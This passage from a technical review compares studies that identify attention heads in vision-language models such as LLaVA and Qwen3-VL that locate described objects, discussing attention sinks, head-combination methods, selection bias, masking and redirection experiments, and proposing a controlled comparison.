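Before selecting localization heads, Kang and colleagues averaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention across layers and heads, a common method for image-only transformers and image generators. They expected the resulting map to show the described object, but it was sparse and noisy, possibly because of attention sinks.

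Park and colleagues show average maps that do concentrate on the described object. In each of their examples, which come from RefCOCO and Toloka, the object is bright in the map averaged over all heads and in the map averaged over just the 20 visual retrieval heads. It is mostly missing from the map averaged over all the other heads.

Both findings are based on a few pictures. Neither team reports how much of the average attention falls inside the object's box across a large set of images, so it is hard to say how much the results differ.

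The two teams' results may differ less than they seem to. In the invented model, suppose that no head attends to the wall and that 20 heads, not three, give the mug 40% of their attention. The mug's average rises from 1.1% to 1.8%, and leaving out those 20 heads returns it to 1%. An average map can therefore show the object even if 98% of the heads don't attend to it. Both teams' results are consistent with few heads attending to the object, but they differ on whether those few raise the average enough for the object to stand out.

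Park and colleagues describe their third map both as an average that leaves out the 20 heads and as the result of masking them, which makes their maps harder to interpret. Leaving heads out of an average changes only the resulting map, while masking them changes what later layers receive, so the remaining heads may attend to different places.

There are at least three differences between the studies that could explain the conflict.

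Kang and colleagues measure attention from the last token of the prompt, which may be a full stop. Park and colleagues measure it from the answer tokens as the model writes them. They compared prompt and answer tokens for ranking heads, but not for making average maps.

Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of text token matters. In *See What You Are Told*, the number of heads that attend mainly to real image content varies from word to word. It is higher for "Sub", the start of "Subway", than for "in", which the model can infer from the question without the picture. A full stop is probably more like "in". However, the sinks were in the same places for every text token in both prompts and answers, so switching to answer tokens might make the object brighter but wouldn't remove them.

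**Older or newer models.** LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and the four models that Park and colleagues studied most closely are from 2025. Kang and colleagues also found sinks in two models newer than LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, which are earlier members of the 2025 models' families. The sinks could still be weaker in the 2025 models, or more heads could attend to the object.

Some averages in LLaVA-1.5 are useful, and averaging over one well-chosen layer may work even when averaging over all layers fails. Chen and colleagues, studying spatial questions, found that attention in layer 17 matched the objects' boxes much better when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly.

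**Training on boxes.** This difference is less clear-cut because LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on RefCOCO. But LLaVA-1.5 is very bad at writing boxes, while the newer models find about 90% of the objects in RefCOCO. Models that are good at locating objects may have more heads that attend to them.

Park and colleagues report the same pattern when a model answers in words, for example when asked about the colour of a banner, so the task of writing a box can't be the whole explanation. But these models had still learned to write boxes, and we don't know how that training affects the pattern.

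Neither team tested any of the three explanations on average maps. The first two wouldn't be difficult to test. One could give LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same photographs, make average maps from the last prompt token and from the answer, and measure the attention inside the box with and without the sinks. Testing the third, the effect of training on boxes, would take two versions of one model.

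### Other ways to combine heads

A plain average weights all heads equally and ignores the value vectors. The table shows the results in the invented model if we weight the heads unequally or take the value vectors into account. For the last row, we assume that the mug's value vectors have length 2 in every head and the wall's have length 0.1.

| Method | Mug | Wall patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.011 | 0.050 |
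| Average of the three heads | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Average of the three heads minus average of the rest | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| Plain average times length of the value vector | 0.022 | 0.005 |

All three alternatives rank the mug above the wall. Kang and colleagues use the method in the second row with their localization heads. It needs no training beyond the search for the heads, but it still includes any sink those heads share with the others.

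The third row uses a negative coefficient to cancel the sink completely. Nobody has to choose such coefficients by hand, because a model can learn them from examples. Clark and colleagues did this for grammar, with a small parser that has to find the word that each word depends on. The probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,a^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k\,a^{(k)}_{ji}\Big)$$

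where $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$. Each of BERT's 144 heads gets two coefficients, one for each direction of attention, and only these 288 numbers are learned. In a second version, the coefficients also depend on the two words, which the parser gets as GloVe vectors (a standard set of word vectors). If the words are "the" and "mug", for example, this parser can give most of the weight to head 8-11, which links "the" to its noun.

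| Method | Words linked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Always choose the next word | 26 |
| Best single head | 34.5 |
| Learned sum of all heads | 61 |
| Learned sum, with coefficients that depend on the words | 77 |
| The same, but with random weights in BERT's layers | 30 |
| Word vectors and distance, without attention | 58 |

Adding the word vectors accounts for 16 points of the gap between the 77% and the best single head's 34.5%, since the learned sum of heads alone gets 61%. The result with random weights shows that the 77% also depends on what BERT has learned, because a parser with the same word vectors performs poorly with untrained heads. Clark and colleagues don't report a score for a plain average, so it's not clear how much of the gain comes from learning the coefficients and how much from using more heads.

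Combining heads suits grammar because grammar consists of many relations, and each head is good at only one or a few. It also helps that the parser chooses only between words, so a head that attends to the separator when its relation is absent adds almost nothing to any candidate's score. In an image map, the attention sinks are among the candidates, so attention to them raises their scores.

Locating an object seems to be more of a single task. The same three heads work well for all kinds of objects in the larger models, and adding a fifth head makes the result worse.

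The last row of the table for the invented model follows Kobayashi and colleagues, who weight attention by the size of the value vectors. They measure $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the vector the head adds from token $j$ to token $i$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix.

In BERT, the lengths of $f(x)$ within a head typically vary by about 22% around their mean, which wouldn't change most maps very much. But in L2 H4, the head with the most variation, they range from 0.96 to 12.66. Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights are almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights.

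Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a task with known answers. They trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word to its German counterpart. The matches were more accurate with vector lengths than with weights alone.

They note that the approach can be extended to all the heads in a layer, and this gives a more faithful summary than any average of weights. The heads' outputs are vectors that the model adds together, so the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ in one layer is

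$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

If two heads each add a vector of length 1, the total has length 2 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions. An average of the weights would be the same in both cases. The measure shows how much a token contributes but not whether the contribution affects the answer, and it covers only one layer at a time.

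None of these three studies compares all the methods on the same task. There is good evidence that a few selected heads can locate described objects in images, but it isn't known whether an average over heads, weighted by vector length, would do as well without a search for the best heads.

### When to use an average

Averaging over heads is the right way to answer a question about total attention. On average, over half of the attention in BERT's middle layers goes to the separator token. Looking at a single head could not have revealed this. The same is true of the share of a model's attention that goes to an image.

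Combining heads also works when they are known to do the same thing. Three localization heads together do better than the best one alone, presumably because each makes slightly different errors.

Averages are misleading when heads do different jobs, whether those heads are in the same layer or in different layers. In one example, the translation model of Kobayashi and colleagues has just output "a" and is about to output "student". The earlier layers attend to "ein", the German for "a", and the later layers attend to "Schüler", or "student". An average over all layers would highlight both words but hide the shift from one to the other.

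A single head is misleading when several heads each hold part of the information. Judged by its best head for grammar, BERT's attention appears to contain little more than word order, but a sum over the heads finds almost twice as many grammatical links as that head does. Small vision-language models may be similar, since using all the heads of DeepSeek-VL-1.3B with a trained module gives much better masks than using three.

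### The best of a thousand heads

A single head can also look good by luck. Suppose we test 1,024 heads on ten pictures of two mugs, and each head attends to one of the mugs at random. The chance that a given head picks the right mug all ten times is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. On average, we should expect one perfect head, and the chance of at least one is 63%. On ten new pictures, that head would get about five right.

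Testing on more pictures reduces the effect of luck. With 100 pictures, the luckiest of the 1,024 heads would be right about 66% of the time, and with 1,000, about 55%. These figures assume that the heads are independent, which real heads aren't. Searching for the best combination of three heads makes the problem much worse, because there are about 178 million combinations. Kang and colleagues avoid this by ranking heads individually and taking the top three.

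The standard protection against chance matches is to choose heads on one set of examples and test them on another. Kang and colleagues did this, and they also chose the heads without using the objects' true locations, which further reduces the risk.

Park and colleagues did use the true boxes, so they have more need of separate test data. They chose heads on 200 examples from RefCOCO and tested them on the other 8,611. In their original version, the test also included the 200 examples. Removing them changed the accuracies by at most 0.11 points, but a small change was likely because they are only about 2% of the total. Masking the same heads also lowers accuracy on seven benchmarks that had no part in the search, which is better evidence against luck.

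A head can do well on separate data from the same source without linking descriptions to objects. If the described object is usually near the centre of the photograph, a head that always attends to the centre will do well on both halves of the dataset. Testing on different kinds of pictures would help, and so would using pairs of descriptions of different objects in the same picture, such as "the mug on the left" and "the mug on the right".

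The comparison also has to account for how the head was chosen. A head selected as the best of a thousand should be compared with the best head from a similar search, not with one random head. Deshpande and Narasimhan made this kind of comparison for coreference and found that the best head of a model with random weights was a much stronger baseline for BERT's best head than the nearest-mention method.

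## Whether different searches find the same heads

Localization heads, visual retrieval heads and gaze heads all attend to the region that a description picks out, so they could be the same heads under three names. The searches that found them measured attention from different tokens, scored heads by different criteria and used different tests.

Two more searches from 2026 cover long documents as well as single pictures. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* looks for what it calls multimodal retrieval heads. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for heads that pick out the part of an image or video needed to answer a question.

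| Heads | Query tokens | What the score rewards | Examples used | Number of heads | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | last token of the description | much attention on the image, in one compact cluster | 1,000 RefCOCO pairs, without boxes | 3 | reading boxes off attention maps |
| Visual retrieval | answer | attention on the described object | 200 RefCOCO descriptions, with boxes | 20 | masking |
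| Gaze | last token of the prompt | attention on the panel asked about | 500 comic strips, six questions each | 100 | redirecting |
| Multimodal retrieval | question | extra attention on the evidence when there is a real question | 120 long inputs per setting | 5% of heads | masking |
| CoRe | question | attention on the relevant region | four datasets of photographs, video and documents | 5% of heads | masking |

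### Three rankings of one model

Gandikota and Bau ranked all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in three ways on the same comic strips. They used their own gaze score, Kang and colleagues' criteria for localization heads, and a score for "image heads" from MaskCD, a method for reducing made-up content in answers. An image head gives far more attention to the image than other heads in its layer do. These are the numbers of heads that the rankings share:

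| Rankings compared | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and localization | 1 | 26 |
| Gaze and image | 0 | 43 |
| Localization and image | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 0 | 13 |

Two random sets of 100 would share about 9 heads, and three random sets would share fewer than one. The rankings agree much more than would be expected by chance, but 44 of the 100 gaze heads are in neither of the other two top-100 lists.

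The differences matter when the heads are redirected. The table gives the percentage of answers about the chosen panel, where guessing would give 16.7%.

| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Localization heads | Image heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 24.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 36.2 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 60.2 | 69.0 |
| 150 | 75.6 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 58.2 |

The top ten image heads include none of the top ten gaze heads, and redirecting those image heads does worse than guessing. The top 100 image heads include 43 gaze heads, and redirecting all 100 reaches 69.0%. Perhaps the shared heads produce most of this effect. Redirecting only the 57 image heads that aren't gaze heads could test this.

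The comparison favours the gaze score, because both the search and the test use comic strips with questions about panels. Gandikota and Bau's version of the localization criteria may also match the original poorly. They averaged over questions before measuring compactness, and they put the attention maps on a 24 × 24 grid, the layout in LLaVA-1.5, although a six-panel strip is much wider than it is high. The grid could change which patches count as touching, which affects spatial entropy. The true overlap between localization heads and gaze heads might be larger than 26.

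Changing the data while keeping the score changes which heads are found much less, at least within one task. In Park and colleagues' lists for Qwen3-VL-8B, 18 of the top 20 visual retrieval heads on RefCOCO are also in the top 20 on Toloka, and 17 are in the top 20 on RefSpatialBench.

Neither team compared visual retrieval heads with gaze heads, although both studied this model. The top 20 visual retrieval heads on RefCOCO are all in layers 17 to 23, and most gaze heads are in layers 20 to 28. These ranges overlap, but each layer has 32 heads, so the two sets could still have few heads in common.

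### Masking heads from other searches

Park and colleagues made a similar comparison by masking heads in four models and measuring how often each model still wrote a correct box on RefCOCO. They masked visual retrieval heads, localization heads and three kinds of heads that retrieve text: the text retrieval heads known from language models, OCR heads, which read words in an image, and VERA heads, which find evidence in long visual documents. Masking visual retrieval heads reduced the rate of correct boxes the most in every model, by a wide margin.

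Park and colleagues conclude that these are a distinct set of heads. They don't report how many heads the sets share, however, and some of the searches are very similar:

| Heads | Query tokens | Score for each query token | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | answer | whether the most-attended token is in the target | words in a text |
| OCR | answer | whether the most-attended token is in the target | words in an image |
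| VERA | answer | total attention on the target | evidence in a visual document |
| Visual retrieval | answer | total attention on the target | an object in a photograph |

All four searches average the scores over examples, so VERA and Park and colleagues make the same three choices. If masking their heads has different effects, the likely reason is that the model had to locate different things during the two searches, although the methods may also use different parts of the answer. A score that works well for finding document heads finds the best heads for objects only if the examples contain objects.

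The test again favors the heads that scored highest, those found by Park and colleagues, because only they were chosen using the same task as the test. The search for localization heads never uses the true boxes, and the other three searches use different tasks. OCR heads might well do better than visual retrieval heads on a test of reading text in images.

### Shared heads in long documents

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* uses the same method to compare heads for text and images. For each head, the researchers add up the attention from the question to the evidence, then subtract the head's attention to the same evidence when the question is just "N/A". Suppose one head gives the evidence 0.30 of its attention with the real question and 0.28 with "N/A", while another gives it 0.12 and 0.01. Their calibrated scores are 0.02 and 0.11, so the second head ranks higher, although the first attends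 more to the evidence.

Across six models and five input lengths, an average of 51% of the top heads for finding a text passage were also top heads for finding an image. When the researchers turned the text passage into a picture, the overlap with the top heads for ordinary text retrieval was 79%. Which heads rank highest seems to depend more on what the model has to find than on whether it is presented as text or as an image. This also fits the weaker effect of masking OCR and VERA heads on object location.

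Two sets of heads that only partly overlap can still have similar effects. Only 60% of the image retrieval heads found in inputs of 8,000 tokens were also selected at 128,000 tokens. Yet in Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens still lowered image retrieval to 0% on the longest inputs. The shared heads may be enough to cause the failure. Likewise, the low overlaps among the rankings by Gandikota and Bau don't prove that the rankings capture different mechanisms.

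The heads also matter in realistic documents, though their effect is harder to isolate there. Masking the combined sets for text and images lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 48.2% to 5.7% on long documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on slides. Masking random heads also lowered the scores, to 32.2% and 52.6%, so part of the drop comes from losing so many heads of any kind.

Sun and colleagues score CoRe heads in nearly the same way, but without the "N/A" comparison. They argue that their score avoids attention sinks because it counts only attention on the relevant region. A head that attends to a sink inside that region would still score highly.

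Sun and colleagues found that about 30 of the 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B's top 5% were the same across all four of their datasets, which included photographs, video and documents. The rankings of all heads correlated at 0.79 to 0.92 between datasets. When they ranked heads by total attention on the image instead, high scores were spread over many more heads. Masking the top CoRe heads did much more harm on long documents than masking the lowest-ranked heads.

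*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) covers 18 models, some of which also process sound. Retrieval heads shared across types of input make up fewer than 2% of all heads, and removing them also harms spatial perception and visual mathematics. This suggests that a small core of heads is common to different tasks, while other heads vary with the task. It is unknown whether the 13 heads shared by all three rankings of Qwen3-VL-8B belong to such a core.

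### The LLaVA puzzle

In LLaVA models, the results of reading, masking and redirecting seem to conflict:

| Model | Experiment | Result | With random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | read boxes from three localization heads | 87.2% correct | not reported |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | mask 20 heads at positions found in Magma-8B | accuracy falls from 85.8% to 5.8% | 77.8% remains |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | redirect 160 gaze heads | 39.0% of answers follow | 13.8% |
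| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | redirect 100 gaze heads | 35.3% of answers follow | 26.7% |

If a few heads reliably find the object, and a model can't locate objects without a few heads, redirecting such heads should change which object the model describes. But the two LLaVA-NeXT models have different language models, so their heads may not correspond. The tasks also differ. Park and colleagues asked for boxes around objects in photographs, while Gandikota and Bau asked about comic strips squashed into squares.

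All these results could be true even within one model. Suppose ten heads attend to the blue mug, and each adds one unit of evidence for whatever it attends to. The model names an object only if it has at least seven units of evidence.

| Intervention | Evidence for blue | Evidence for green | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | blue mug |
| Mask four heads | 6 | 0 | neither |
| Redirect the same four heads to the green mug | 6 | 4 | neither |
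| Redirect seven heads to the green mug | 3 | 7 | green mug |

The attention maps of any four of these heads show the correct mug, and the model can't answer when those four are masked. Redirecting four heads to the green mug isn't enough to make the model choose it, because the other six still attend to the blue one. If the model needed only three units, it could answer with four heads masked, so those heads would show the correct mug without being necessary for the answer.

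A real model may start giving incoherent answers before enough heads have been redirected. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the gaze heads had their largest measured advantage over random heads when Gandikota and Bau redirected only 25 heads (25.0% against 9.7%). With 200 heads, the gaze heads did slightly worse than random heads, and 52% of the answers were incoherent.

The gaze search may also select the wrong heads in LLaVA. Gandikota and Bau show where the top 100 heads are in five other model families, and the heads are most widely spread in LLaVA-1.5, with some in early layers. They compared gaze heads with localization heads only in Qwen3-VL-8B. Redirecting the localization heads of LLaVA-1.5, or the visual retrieval heads of LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, would show whether the problem is the choice of heads or the model. If those heads steered the answer well, the frozen encoder probably would not explain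 the low scores.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Visual information can reach the answer without heads that attend to the image from the last token. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* distinguishes a direct route, in which the last token attends to the image, from a text route, in which the words of the question attend to the image and the last token then attends to those words.

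To find out which route Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses, the researchers took pairs of images with the same question but different answers. They ran the model on one image and replaced the vectors of the question's words with those from its run on the other. If the answer changes to the other image's answer, the model uses the text route. Separately, they blocked each route's access to the image.

| Task | Answers that follow the copied text (shapes) | Answers that follow the copied text (photographs) | Accuracy change when the question can't attend to the image (photographs) | Accuracy change when the last token can't (photographs) |
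|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% | −18.3 | +3.6 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% | −34.9 | −1.5 |

The model normally names objects by the direct route, but blocking that route does no harm, evidently because the vectors for the question's words carry the same information as a backup. When the researchers replaced photographs with noise and copied in these vectors from a normal run, the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly. Blocking a route therefore shows whether the model can manage without it, but not whether the model normally uses it.

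The prompt's wording can also change which route the model uses. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied much more on the text route to name objects. This may help explain why masking heads at the last token had no effect in Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice test.

These experiments test groups of tokens, so they don't identify the heads on either route, but they suggest another explanation for the LLaVA puzzle. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, preventing the question's words from attending to the image lowered accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Preventing the last token from attending to the image lowered it by only half a percentage point. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy didn't fall in either case.

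LLaVA-1.5 may therefore depend mainly on heads that are active at the question's words. Gandikota and Bau redirect heads at every token, but they select those heads by their attention from the last token, so their search could miss the ones active earlier. Localization heads are also selected by their attention from the last token, and they could attend to the right object there after the model has already passed on the information it needs.

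### What a direct comparison would need

A fair comparison would use the same model, pictures, query tokens, number of heads and intervention for every search. Qwen3-VL-8B would be convenient because several teams have already studied it. Each picture could be a photograph of two mugs, with one question about each mug.

Researchers could compute each score with three different sets of query tokens: the question's words, the last token of the prompt and the answer. If the rankings agreed when the query tokens were the same, much of the present disagreement would be about when heads attend to an object, not which heads do it. Each set of heads would then need all three tests: how well its attention maps match the right mug, how far accuracy falls when its heads can't attend to the image, and how often the answer changes when its heads attend to the other mug. Random heads from the same layers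 would be the control.

The answers should include both boxes and words, since heads found using one may do badly on the other. Testing the heads that only one search selects would show whether they add anything to the shared heads. Repeating all this in LLaVA-1.5 would give results from one model instead of three different LLaVA models.
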